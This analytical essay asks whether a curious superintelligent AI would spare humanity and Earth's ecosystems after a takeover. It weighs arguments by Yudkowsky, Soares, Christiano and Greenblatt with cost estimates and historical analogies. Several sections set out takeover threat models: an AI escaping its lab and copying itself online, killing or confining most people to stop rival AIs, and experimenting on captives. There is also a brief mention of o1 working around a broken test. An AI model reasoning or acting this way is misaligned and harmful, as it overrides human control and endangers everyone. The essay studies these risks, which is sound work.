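The smallpox virus is one of the few things that people have deliberately eliminated from nature but chosen to keep. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk in Russia, still hold live virus. The WHO's member governments have repeatedly postponed destroying it because some scientists want it for testing drugs and vaccines, even though researchers have had its full genetic sequence since the 1990s.

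Researchers still want the original even though they have a record of it, which supports part of the preservation argument. But they want only a small amount, kept in freezers behind several locked doors, and they would stop any of it from spreading. An AI that considered humans both informative and dangerous might likewise keep only a few of us, confined and prevented from spreading.

People also keep seeds and cells in freezers. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside an Arctic mountain, holds more than 1.3 million samples of crop seeds. A "Frozen Zoo" in San Diego stores living cells from more than 1,000 species. Frozen material like this can be used to produce living plants and animals. In 2015, researchers who had lost access to their seed bank during Syria's civil war took seeds out of the vault and grew new plants. In 2020, scientists cloned a black-footed ferret from cells that colleagues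 had frozen in 1988. An AI could store human cells in the same way and keep humanity from going extinct, in a biologist's sense, without keeping anyone alive.

The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, are the most encouraging case. Perhaps 50 to 200 people live there by hunting, fishing and gathering, and they usually drive visitors away with arrows. Indian law forbids anyone to approach within about nine kilometres. The islanders remain together on their island and keep their customs, and nobody experiments on them.

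Curiosity has harmed the people of North Sentinel Island. In 1880 a curious British officer, Maurice Vidal Portman, carried off an elderly couple and four children to Port Blair. All six fell ill, the couple died, and he sent the children back with presents. Anthropologists would still love to know what language the islanders speak, but the Indian government keeps them out because visitors could bring fatal diseases and because the islanders have made it clear that they want to be left alone. An AI that left us alone for the same reasons would need to respect our wishes more than it wanted to know about us.

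Being left alone also has disadvantages. If a child on the island gets appendicitis, no surgeon comes. A human reserve under a strict rule against interference might be free but have no new medicines.

### Pandas, earwigs and parasites

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the whole analogy in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of their online supplement. Their main objection is that an AI would probably have strange desires that don't include a human-like wish to conserve nature. They also argue that such a wish would not save us even if the AI had it.

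One argument is that people want to preserve the parts of nature that appeal to their other values. Pandas have many defenders, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog had few, and malaria-carrying mosquitoes, which help to kill about half a million children a year, have almost none. The argument doesn't rely on the fact that conservation often loses to other goals, since better technology might let people have both.

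It is even less clear that people would preserve parasites unchanged. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the animals' flesh. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether people with perfect technology would leave this as it is. People might alter the flies to supply an anaesthetic or to lay their eggs in plants. An AI might similarly find some human states of mind abhorrent and breed people without loneliness or without music. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that to get an AI that lets people flourish, somebody would have to make it care about that in particular.

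People's treatment of screwworms supports this. The United States and its neighbours spent decades eradicating the flies from North and Central America by releasing sterilised males, and hardly anyone objected on the flies' behalf.

Still, most conservationists don't want to redesign wild animals. They want wolves to go on living as wolves, which includes eating deer. An AI with this attitude would leave our music alone, but it would have the same reason not to cure our cancers. An AI that altered humans out of compassion might cure the cancers and then change things we would rather keep. Either AI could be said to preserve humanity. To get the cures without the other changes, people would need an AI that asked them what they wanted and took the answer seriously.

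### Would a cleverer mind care more?

The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that human concern for nature has widened as people learned more, so it has not been arbitrary. In 1970 the biologist Roger Payne released recordings of humpback whales singing, which helped turn the public against whaling. In 2022 Britain extended its animal welfare law to octopuses, crabs and lobsters after a review of the evidence that they can feel pain. If people can come to care about crabs by reading about their nervous systems, an AI that understood every animal perfectly might care about all of them.

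In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer gives one explanation of why any reasoning being might extend moral concern to other species. He argues that people who justify their actions to one another have to give reasons that don't depend on who is speaking. Once they accept that their own pain matters, they find it hard to explain why the same pain wouldn't matter in someone else, and eventually in an animal.

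But in each of these cases people already thought suffering was bad, and then learned which animals could suffer. An agent that had never cared about suffering could read the same review and learn only that crabs suffer. The paperclip-maker might use that knowledge to trap crabs more effectively. Singer's argument also starts with someone who wants to justify their actions to others, and an AI that could do as it liked might not want to.

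Studying a species has not always led people to protect it. Soviet whaling fleets killed nearly 180,000 more whales than they reported between the 1940s and the 1970s. Biologists sailed with the fleets and knew how fast the whales were disappearing. Some objected and others kept secret records, but the killing went on because the managers had quotas to meet.

The history of human morality doesn't show whether concern for other species comes mostly from intelligence or from human psychology, because only one highly intelligent species has built a civilisation. Humans also evolved to look after helpless infants, to feel for creatures with faces and to worry about what their neighbours think, so nobody has seen how intelligence without those traits would treat other species. Today's language models are not an independent test, because they learned about animals from human writing. Psychology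 still seems the better explanation, because if understanding alone produced concern, people would not care so much more about pandas than about earwigs.

### The zoo hypothesis

A second civilisation would be useful evidence, and some people think one may already be protecting us. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the radio astronomer John Ball tried to explain why humans have never met aliens, although the galaxy is old enough for many civilisations to have arisen. He suggested that advanced aliens may know about us but avoid contact because they have set the Earth aside as something like a wilderness area or a zoo.

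This is a helpful thought experiment. It consistently describes a powerful intelligence that could use our planet for something else and chooses not to. If it were true, it would also tell us something about how the keepers treat us, since they did nothing to stop the Black Death.

Astronomers have found no sign of alien civilizations, which is what they would see whether the galaxy is empty or aliens are preserving Earth like a zoo and carefully hiding themselves. The silence is therefore not evidence that advanced minds preserve other species. Earth's survival isn't evidence either, because people could only ask the question on a planet that nobody had dismantled.

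The hypothesis also requires every civilisation within reach to leave us alone. If there were 20, each with an independent 90% chance of leaving us alone, the chance that all of them would is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A single powerful civilisation could impose the rule on the others, much as India does around North Sentinel, but the outcome would then depend on that civilisation's values.

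## What sparing the Earth would cost an AI

Aliens who controlled a whole galaxy would lose very little by leaving one planet alone, and a superintelligence might eventually be in the same position. This possibility is the best support for the fourth premise of the preservation argument, that the knowledge is worth more to the AI than what it gives up by keeping living things. If A is tiny in the inequality L − R > A, even a mild interest in living things could be enough to save them.

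### The Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. At the Earth's distance d, its light covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc with an area of πr². Its share of the light is therefore

πr² ÷ 4πd² = (r ÷ 2d)² = (6,371 km ÷ 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Schmidhuber draws a hopeful conclusion from this in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017). Space is hostile to humans but suits robots, and it offers far more resources than Earth's biosphere. He expects only some AIs to stay fascinated with life, and most to turn to space and build self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt. He is probably right that most of the resources are in space, but he also expects those factories to transform the solar system, which includes the Earth.

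*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) is Yudkowsky's reply to people who find the size of the solar system reassuring. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion at the time. If you take the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth, the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77.18. He could easily afford to send that to a stranger, but that gives him no reason to do so. Similarly, an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would get slightly less energy if it left a gap for the Earth, so it would leave no gap if it had no use for anything on Earth.

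Offering Arnault something in return might not help either. Someone who hopes to sell him a cookie for $77 needs him to want it that much and to have no cheaper way of getting one. Similarly, an AI might value what it could learn from a forest more than the sunlight that falls on it, and still clear the forest if it could learn the same thing from an experiment that used fewer resources.

An AI might not want the last billionth of the sunlight, since plenty of people stop working once they have enough. Yudkowsky answers that a company whose AI escaped to the woods with one small solar panel would consider that AI a failure and build another. He also thinks that training AIs on harder and harder problems makes them persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found a way to start the program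 itself and made it output the answer. That shows persistence at a task, which is quite different from wanting all of a star's light. But a single AI that did want all of it would be enough to shade the Earth, unless other AIs stopped it.

Yudkowsky's argument holds for an AI that is completely indifferent to life on Earth. He allows an exception for one with "some fondness" for something here that needs sunlight, and adds that if engineers could produce that fondness, the solar system would not need to be large. All human bodies run on only about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. The amount the AI controls still matters because it determines how much fondness is enough. An AI that had only the Earth would have to give up everything to leave it alone. If it had the Sun's whole output, it would give up 4.5 parts in ten billion, and with a galaxy of 100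 billion similar stars, the fraction would be 100 billion times smaller. The calculation doesn't depend on why the AI wants the Earth to stay as it is, so curiosity could take the place of fondness.

An AI might also want the Sun's matter. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of us, and that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with its mass and energy. Leaving the Sun alone would mean giving up all that matter, although the AI could take the Sun apart and light the Earth with lamps instead.

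### People are cheaper than forests

The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion is the price of sunlight for the entire planet. People need much less. One person needs about 250 square metres of good wheat field, so eight billion people need about two million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mexico. At about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, those fields would use

2 × 10^12 m² × 200 W = 4 × 10^14 W,

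which is about one trillionth of the Sun's output. On this rough estimate, sunlight for the whole Earth costs more than 400 times as much as sunlight for humanity's food.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, ranks the options in the same order in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Sheltering people while the oceans boiled would take even less, and keeping them only as software might take about a trillionth. An AI with a weak interest in humans could therefore save them and nothing else. Forests and reefs would survive where they are only if the AI also valued them, or valued people's wish to keep them.

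### Is a faint interest enough?

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) argues, as Yudkowsky does, that an indifferent AI would destroy life on Earth. Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who helped develop the training of language models from human feedback, replied that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. He wrote that even a tiny preference about whether humans live would outweigh that gain.

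Christiano thinks such preferences are quite likely. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more on the environment, strangers, and even respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI's preferences would probably be messy too, and it would have interacted with the civilisation that built it.

Soares answered that making an AI care even a tiny bit about us, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it share all our values. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but expects it to build an improved imitation rather than keep existing people. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky repeated the point in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their supplement. They write that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not 95% nice, because many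 reasons for acting nicely would not lead it to leave us anything.

Some faint preferences would be worse for humans than none. As the same argument continued in the comments on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, a commenter asked why an AI with a trace of kindness couldn't also take a trace of pleasure in its enemies' suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about people in a way that conflicted with what we want, and rejected only the claim that it wouldn't care about them at all. Faint curiosity is no safer, since an AI that was curious about forests might be more curious about what happens to a planet when its oceans boil.

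A slight preference for preserving the Earth also doesn't necessarily mean that an AI would devote a small share of its resources to it. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagines a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. The shopper spends all the fruit money on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. If preserving the Earth means giving up one distant galaxy, an AI that would rather use that galaxy for its own projects will do so, even if it already has billions of others.

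Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources however much it could do with that billionth. He finds this kind fairly natural, and notes that even people who try to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The commenter thinks this kind of caring poorly describes an ordinary AI trained by rewards. Neither has much evidence, because no AI has faced such a choice.

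Curiosity can justify giving up a small share of an AI's energy if each additional star adds less to its knowledge than the last. Suppose one AI learns a trillion facts a year from each star whose energy it uses. Using the Earth's sunlight would add about 450 facts a year, so the AI will spare the Earth only while it learns more than that from living things, not counting anything it could learn from records. Owning more stars doesn't change this. Now suppose a second AI learns a trillion facts each time it doubles its computing power. If it has one star, it loses about 650 facts in total by giving up the Earth's light. If it has a billion stars, it loses less than a millionth of one fact, so a single fact that it could learn only from living things would be reason enough to spare the Earth.

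The AI with the seed machines resembles the first of these, because it gains as much from each new puzzle as from the last. An AI that wanted to understand nature might be more like the second, since it would learn little from the billionth ordinary star after studying the others. Curiosity is therefore more likely than a wish for paperclips to leave an AI with little to lose by sparing the Earth, though that doesn't mean the AI would find the Earth interesting.

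Curiosity might also lead aliens to pay an AI to keep humans, even if they didn't care about our survival. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay suggests that some buyers might be merely interested in us, and calls them "Weird Curious Zookeepers". They might prefer an untouched copy of humanity, held in stasis, to a living population that had changed over millions of years. If so, they might not pay for humans to go on living, as kinder buyers might.

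In later replies to comments, Greenblatt put more weight on deals than on kindness. He estimated a chance of about 35% that an AI would care enough for its own reasons to spend at least a ten-billionth of its resources on us. He gave a 75% chance that others would offer it enough to do so, provided the AI cared about such deals and nobody outbid them. He also raised his estimate of the chance that rapid industrial growth would kill most people, or do something equally bad to them, from about 25% to about 35%. These are guesses, but they show that he isn't confident an AI would spend even a tiny share of its resources on sparing us.

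### Delay, heat and competition

Until an AI has factories in space, it has only the Earth to build with, so sparing the Earth means building more slowly. Christiano guesses that keeping the planet habitable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. If the AI expects to use the Sun's energy for the next five billion years, it would lose one part in 60 billion of that energy by starting a month late, which is even less than it would lose by letting sunlight reach the Earth.

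The same month is expensive for an AI that is impatient. If it values resources 10% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay costs it

1 − 1.1^(−1/12) ≈ 0.8%

of everything it hopes to gain, or about 500 million times as much. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would have less interest in taking over the world in the first place, and would be readier to make a deal with people. A curious AI would at least get something for the delay, because it could study the Earth while it waited.

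Much of the delay would come from heat. Suppose an AI's fusion-powered industry starts at humanity's present energy use and doubles every month. After about six months, it would use 60 times as much energy, and its waste heat would warm the Earth as much as a 1% brighter Sun would. About seven months later, its waste heat would equal all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The Earth's surface would have to be roughly 55°C hotter to shed twice as much heat as it does now, and extra water vapour in the air would trap more heat and warm it further. Frogs and people would die well before then, even if no machine intended to harm them. Christiano considers this kind of industrial damage much more important than any plan to surround the Sun.

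The AI could avoid overheating the Earth by stopping its growth here after six months and expanding in space instead. It would still have 60 times humanity's present energy supply to build and launch factories, so the delay could plausibly be short. But it would have to make that choice before the heat became a problem for its own machines.

Forests would also be worth more as fuel at this stage. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of living things gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, although he had not checked the figure for years. Estimates of total plant mass suggest he is roughly right for land. Burning everything alive would supply humanity's present energy use for about 30 years, which might be useful to an AI in a hurry. The Sun gives off the same amount of energy in about 50 millionths of a second, so an AI that had surrounded the Sun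 with solar collectors would have no need to burn forests.

If AIs are competing, one could lose a lot from even a short delay. Suppose two AIs have equal numbers of factories, double them every month, and will eventually divide space in proportion to what they have built. If one pauses for a month to protect the Earth's climate, it ends up with half as many factories as its rival and gets a third of space instead of half, which means losing a third of what it would have had. If both waited, neither would lose more than the one part in 60 billion.

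Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die out after a takeover. Soares doubts that they would fight over resources for long, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. The AIs might also agree to divide everything between them, including the Earth. For living things to benefit from an agreement, at least one AI would have to care enough about them to ask for a pause and offer something in return.

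### People who can fight back

A month's delay would matter much less to the AI than defeat. Soares argues that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them well enough to stop every attempt to build one.

Christiano disagrees in the case of an AI that has already won. He writes that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent police for every human would take few resources compared with the food the humans ate. Humans policed this way would be safe from extermination but not free to do as they liked.

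The AI would have no such police during the takeover. Suppose leaving people alive raises its chance of defeat by one in a thousand. If it stands to gain everything by winning, sparing us would lose it, on average, a thousandth of everything. That is more than two million times what it would lose by leaving the Earth its sunlight. An interest in humans that would easily protect them after the takeover could therefore be much too weak to protect them during it.

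Killing people also carries risks, which the AI would have to weigh against any gain. An attack might fail and provoke retaliation, and one that succeeded before the AI could run the power stations without people would shut them down. Greenblatt notes that an AI might keep more human allies by killing fewer people, and that plotters who seize a government often do best by avoiding bloodshed. But those plotters usually want a population to govern, and an AI may not. He expects more deaths if the AI is weak, because a weak AI has fewer ways to be sure of winning. He thinks a takeover could kill anywhere from almost nobody to a majority of people.

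In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin argued that either relatively few people would die or humanity would go extinct, with an outcome in between probably ruled out. He doubts that people would passively let industrial growth kill them. If they saw the oceans starting to heat up, they would fight, which would give the AI a new reason to kill them. His argument undermines the hope that an AI could be nearly indifferent to humans and still leave many of them alive.

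In *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, the forum writer who compared humanity to a silver mine ranks preserving complexity below an AI's self-preservation and makes the argument conditional on "the absence of a survival threat from humans". This ranking follows from treating knowledge as a means, since an AI can't use what it learns from us if somebody switches it off. An AI whose final goal was knowledge would usually rank them in the same order, because it would learn nothing more once it was switched off.

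The writer imagines that an AI would escape from its laboratory, copy itself across the internet, and quietly work on leaving the planet. Part of it would stay behind to watch us without interfering, since interfering would spoil its observations. This would avoid a war, but an AI in hiding could not openly stop people from building a rival. It would also need factories to leave, and at first it would have only human factories to use.

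An AI has the most to learn from people while its records of them are poor, but that is also when they are most able to defeat it, which weakens the argument that it would preserve them. It could keep learning and remove the threat by imprisoning a few thousand people and killing the rest, since a small group could answer many of its questions and could not build a rival superintelligence. Forests pose no such threat, and an AI that killed people with an engineered virus might leave most ecosystems in better condition than before, until it began to build.

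The table compares these costs as shares of everything the AI hopes to gain. Living things survive a stage only if L − R is larger than the figure given for it. The figures for takeover and growth are only examples, because they depend on the assumptions above.

| Stage | To spare people | To spare ecosystems |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, if people add 1 in 1,000 to the risk of defeat | 1 in 1,000 | Almost nothing |
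| Growth on Earth, one patient AI | Up to 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 60 billion |
| Growth on Earth, one impatient AI | Up to 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Growth on Earth, racing a rival | Up to a third | A third |
| Industry around the whole Sun | About 1 in a trillion | 4.5 in 10 billion |

During the growth stages, the AI might have to give up less to spare people than to spare ecosystems, because it could put people in shelters. People who say that the solar system is large are thinking of the last row. Curiosity could easily be a strong enough motive for the AI to give up that much, but only living things that had survived the takeover and the building of the factories would benefit.

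## How long the interest would last and how the studied would fare

An AI with solar collectors around the whole Sun could preserve the Earth for billions of years, but it would need a continuing reason to do so. Schmidhuber does not expect curiosity to last that long. He told The Hindu that AIs would be very interested in us, but only as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he said, "Once they understand it, they lose interest."

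This follows from his own theory of curiosity, since an AI rewarded for compression progress gets no further reward from studying a frog once it has found all the frog's patterns. Rewards for information gain run out in the same way. The fifth premise of the preservation argument, that the AI's reasons for keeping living things would last, therefore holds only if living things stay at least partly mysterious to the AI.

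### When the Earth stops being worth studying

Suppose that studying the Earth yields 1,000/t units of knowledge in year t. The AI learns 1,000 units in the first year, 500 in the second and 100 in the tenth. If it used the Earth's matter for something else, such as a particle collider, it would learn 5 units every year. It will keep the Earth as long as

1,000 ÷ t > 5,

which stops being true in year 200. By then it has learned about 5,900 units, half of them in the first ten years.

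Under this formula, there is no limit to what the AI could eventually learn from the Earth. But another 200 years of study would yield only about 690 units, while the collider would yield 1,000. An AI could therefore lose interest in people long before it fully understood them.

A faster AI would lose interest sooner. If it thought and worked 100 times as fast, the collider would yield 500 units a year, and the AI would turn to it after two years instead of 200. It could not speed up everything, though, because an oak would take just as long to grow.

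On the other hand, the AI might gain very little from the Earth's matter. If it already used the energy of many stars, and learned little from each extra one, it might gain only a millionth of a unit a year by replacing the Earth with a collider. It would then keep studying the Earth for a billion years. The best reason to expect such long study is therefore that the AI would lose little by sparing the Earth, even though its interest would fade quickly.

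An AI might also think it understood something when it didn't. Schmidhuber pointed out on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Newton's law of gravity left small deviations unexplained. Albert Einstein accounted for them more than 200 years later.

The best-known deviation was in Mercury's orbit. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found it in 1859, largely by studying old records of Mercury passing in front of the Sun. An AI that lost interest in the planets after Newton and dismantled Mercury could still have found this important clue if it had good records.

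Interest in history might last longer. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, predicts that AI scientists will be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation, which he dates from the start of farming about 13,000 years ago. This is plausible, since people still study how farming began. But an AI in the year 5000 that wanted to know how AI started would probably learn more from emails written in 2026 than from the people around it. Living descendants can still be useful evidence, just as linguists reconstruct lost languages by comparing modern ones. An AI that kept people for this purpose would have a reason to stop them from changing.

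### Exploring and exploiting

An AI that wants knowledge only as a means to other goals would stop studying us for a different reason. It has to divide its time between exploring (trying things with unknown results) and exploiting (using the best thing it has found so far).

In the textbook version, an agent chooses among levers. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 6. Another has a 25% chance of always giving 10 and a 75% chance of always giving 2. The first pull of the unknown lever gives 4 on average, which is 2 less than the known lever. But there is a 25% chance that the agent gains an extra 4 on every later pull, an average gain of 1 per pull. The agent should try the unknown lever if it has more than three pulls left, and should never try it on the last pull.

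A longer future justifies more exploring, but even an AI with a very long future may eventually stop. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecakes and controls a billion galaxies. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind, never making the same cheesecake twice. Once further improvements become too small to matter, it abruptly switches to turning the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found, and eats that until the end of time, not caring that a human would be bored.

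If people somehow held clues to a better cheesecake, this AI would want them only while it was exploring. A million years would be a long reprieve for a species only about 300,000 years old, but the AI would have no reason to leave the Earth until last.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the tastiness of a recipe never changes. If it did, the AI would have to keep checking, although a small sample might be enough. They also assume that the AI doesn't mind repetition. An AI that wanted knowledge for its own sake would mind, because it can't discover the same thing twice. It would never stop exploring, but it would move on from the Earth when it found something more informative, even though Musk hopes that its love of novelty would make it keep us.

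### Can living things stay interesting?

People and ecosystems would keep changing while the AI studied them. New species evolve, and people invent new songs, religions and kinds of government. Suppose these changes supply n extra units of knowledge every year. The AI then keeps the Earth as long as

1,000 ÷ t + n > 5.

| New knowledge from change each year (n) | When the AI loses interest |
|---|---|
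| 0 | Year 200 |
| 3 | Year 500 |
| 4 | Year 1,000 |
| 4.9 | Year 10,000 |
| 5 or more | Never |

To hold the AI's interest forever, living things must produce new knowledge at least as fast as the best alternative. Changes in them count only if they contain patterns the AI can learn, which rules out noise, and if the AI can't predict them or find them in a simulation.

Evolution is probably too slow to keep an AI interested. If two species in every 10,000 die out naturally each century, and new ones replace them at the same rate, 10 million species will produce about 20 new ones a year, most of them very similar to their parent species. Human culture changes much faster, so people could remain interesting for longer than forests. An AI would already know most of what human scientists discovered, but it might not be able to predict what teenagers would find funny in 50 years.

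However, the alternatives would change too. Schmidhuber expects trillions of different kinds of AI to compete in niches that quickly appear and disappear, which sounds like a richer source of novelty than human culture. If the knowledge gained each year from the alternative to the Earth grew by 1% annually, it would rise from 5 units to about 105,000 in a thousand years. Human culture would have to become more surprising at the same rate to keep up.

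Schmidhuber finds this reassuring because he thinks the AIs' lack of interest would give us a kind of protection. AIs that found us dull would have no reason to experiment on us. But they would also have no reason to leave us sunlight, so this protection works only if they go elsewhere and don't need what they leave behind.

### Fruit flies and hens

While an AI was still interested, it might treat people very badly. Alexander remarked on Astral Codex Ten that scientists' curiosity rarely ends well for fruit flies, yet fruit flies fit the other five premises closely. Biologists want to understand heredity, and they have learned a great deal about it from the flies over more than a century. The flies need little food or space. Laboratories also had to keep them alive, because for most of that time nobody could reliably freeze and revive them. Technicians maintain tens of thousands of strains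 by regularly moving flies into fresh containers.

The sixth premise is that being studied is good for the subjects. In 1927 the geneticist Hermann Muller reported that he had caused mutations in fruit flies with X-rays, and researchers have since bred flies with legs growing where their antennae should be. The species is very secure, but although nobody knows how much a fly feels, it's hard to see how these experiments benefit the individual flies.

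Alexander also imagines an AI keeping people in tanks and poking at them to see what happens. He doesn't say why their suffering would be informative, but biologists often learn what a part of the body does by seeing what goes wrong without it. Much of what neuroscientists know about memory comes from Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new memories after a surgeon removed parts of his brain in 1953 to try to cure his epilepsy. Researchers would not repeat the operation just to learn more, because they care about patients or at least have to obey the law, but an AI that was merely curious would have neither reason to hold back.

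Some of a curious AI's experiments might help the people it studied. It might cure malaria in half of the world's villages to see how their economies changed. But it would choose this experiment for what it could learn, and would be just as willing to introduce malaria where there was none.

In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) reaches a similar conclusion, although he dismisses the idea that a badly programmed AI would destroy the world and thinks greater intelligence helps an agent understand ethics. He considers maximising wisdom as one goal for a godlike AI, but calls it "rather ruthless" because an AI that wanted only to understand might torture people to measure how much pain they could tolerate. It might also become an "infovore" that devours whole star systems to store them in a digital archive.

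He would combine curiosity with another goal, such as preserving as much life as possible. This could protect ecosystems better than it protects people. He also warns that an AI with the goal of preserving life and culture might kill many humans if they threatened the biosphere.

An AI that valued people for one thing could make their lives miserable even without cruel experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with egg farming in the If Anyone Builds It supplement. Farmers had no better way to make eggs than to keep hens, so hens survived in enormous numbers. But the cheapest way to get the most eggs was to confine them in very unpleasant conditions and breed them to lay more. The hen's wild ancestor lays perhaps a dozen eggs a year, while a modern hen lays about 300. Hatcheries kill most male chicks of laying breeds soon after hatching because males don't lay eggs.

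Some countries have banned the smallest cages. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that pressure for such bans comes from people who care about hens at least a little, since wanting eggs is no reason to make hens comfortable. They add that companies are already trying to make beef without cows. If an AI found a better source of whatever it wanted from people, it would have no reason to keep them, even in miserable conditions.

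### Does a good observer keep its distance?

A farmer can cage hens without making their eggs less useful, but caged people are a poor guide to how free people behave. For this reason, the forum writer who compares humanity to a silver mine expects an AI to watch us without interfering.

Studying captive animals has misled biologists before. In the 1940s Rudolf Schenkel described struggles for rank among wolves in a zoo, and his work helped to spread the idea that an "alpha" wolf has to fight its way to the top of a pack. Field biologists later found that a typical wild pack is a pair of parents with their young.

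But an AI can't answer every question by watching. Suppose it wants to know whether eating fish helps people on an island live to 70. Half of the 1,000 islanders are rich, and 90% of the rich reach 70, compared with 50% of the poor. Fish makes no difference, but 80% of the rich eat it and only 20% of the poor do. The fish-eaters are 400 rich people and 100 poor people, of whom 360 + 50 = 410, or 82%, reach 70. Only 58% of the 500 who don't eat fish reach 70, so fish looks very healthy.

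The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference between observing something and making it happen:

P(reaches 70 | eats fish) = 82%

P(reaches 70 | do(eats fish)) = 70%

The first line describes the people who already eat fish, and the second describes what would happen if the AI made everyone eat it. The AI could find the second figure by tossing a coin to decide who ate fish, so that rich and poor people were equally likely to eat it.

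If the AI knew who was rich, it wouldn't need the experiment, because it could compare rich people with one another and see that 90% of them reach 70 whatever they eat. A superintelligence might measure so much about everyone that it could answer many such questions just by watching, but it could rarely be certain that it had measured everything relevant.

Some things also happen only if somebody makes them happen. Herodotus tells of an Egyptian king who wanted to know which language children would speak first if they heard none. He could not learn this by watching ordinary families, so he gave two newborn babies to a shepherd and ordered that nobody speak in front of them.

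Other questions, such as how a society develops without an AI's influence, require the AI to leave people alone. An AI with many islands could experiment on some and leave others alone. Ecologists at Hubbard Brook in New Hampshire did this with valleys in the 1960s. They cut down every tree in one small valley, used herbicides to stop the forest from growing back, and compared its stream with those in valleys they hadn't touched.

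The number of experiments affects how many people the AI would leave alone. Suppose it compares k different treatments with one untouched group, and results vary equally within every group. It gets the most precise comparisons by making the untouched group √k times as large as each treated group. The untouched share of the population is then

√k ÷ (k + √k) = 1 ÷ (1 + √k).

A very curious AI would have many treatments to try, and the more it tries, the smaller the share of people it leaves alone. With one treatment, it leaves half of the people alone. With 100, it leaves about 9% alone, and with 10,000, only about 1%.

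Even the untouched group might suffer. From 1932 to 1972, US government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, followed 399 Black men with syphilis to see what the disease did if left untreated. They withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure, because curing the men would have ended the study. An AI that wanted to see how people coped with disease might likewise withhold a cure it had.

Özkural proposes a "prime directive" that would forbid an AI to interfere with the activities of any other intelligent agent, and a related rule against physical damage or anything that shortens an agent's life. He admits that an AI with only the prime directive would be awkward to be around, so he would add social instincts. These rules could protect people much better than curiosity, but developers would have to build them in, because an AI guided by curiosity alone would have reason to interfere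 whenever it could learn more from an experiment.

### Could simulated people suffer?

An AI might spare living people by experimenting on simulated ones. This would be an improvement only if the simulated people suffered less.

Philosophers disagree about whether simulated people could suffer. John Searle argued that a computer simulation of a mind need not have a mind, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. David Chalmers defended the opposite view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person behaves as before and still complains when something hurts. Chalmers thinks it very implausible that the pain would fade while the person went on sincerely reporting it. If he is right, an accurate enough simulation of a brain could suffer too.

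Schmidhuber's standard for consciousness is much lower. He says simple conscious machines have existed since 1991, because a system that predicts the results of its own actions will form a representation of itself and use it in planning. Most researchers would probably want more evidence. If he is right, even fairly crude simulated people might be conscious.

Özkural argues that a robot controlled by a simulation of a person's brain should have legal rights, because it would understand human conventions and be responsible for its actions. He would not let anyone fit a simulation of him with a kill switch. But a curious AI would have no more reason to respect these rights than the rights of living people.

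The risk that simulated people would suffer depends partly on what the AI wants to know. It could study traffic with crude simulated citizens that would probably feel nothing. But to predict exactly how a particular person would react to torture, it might have to reproduce most of what happens in that person's brain. The experiments that would be cruellest to perform on living people may therefore also require the simulations most likely to suffer.

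Alexander imagines an AI that eventually simulates a trillion entities resembling intelligent life. If there were only a 10% chance that such entities could suffer, the expected number capable of suffering would be 100 billion, more than ten times the number of people alive today. Life on a human reserve on Earth could be pleasant while far more simulated people had terrible lives.

### Is captivity better than extinction?

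The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures with AI in his book *Life 3.0*. In the "zookeeper" future, according to *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Shortform's *The 3 Possible Negative Effects of AI In the Future* explains that the AI might keep them out of casual curiosity and put little effort into making their lives fulfilling. It compares this to the end of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which godlike aliens keep an astronaut in a kind of human zoo to study him.

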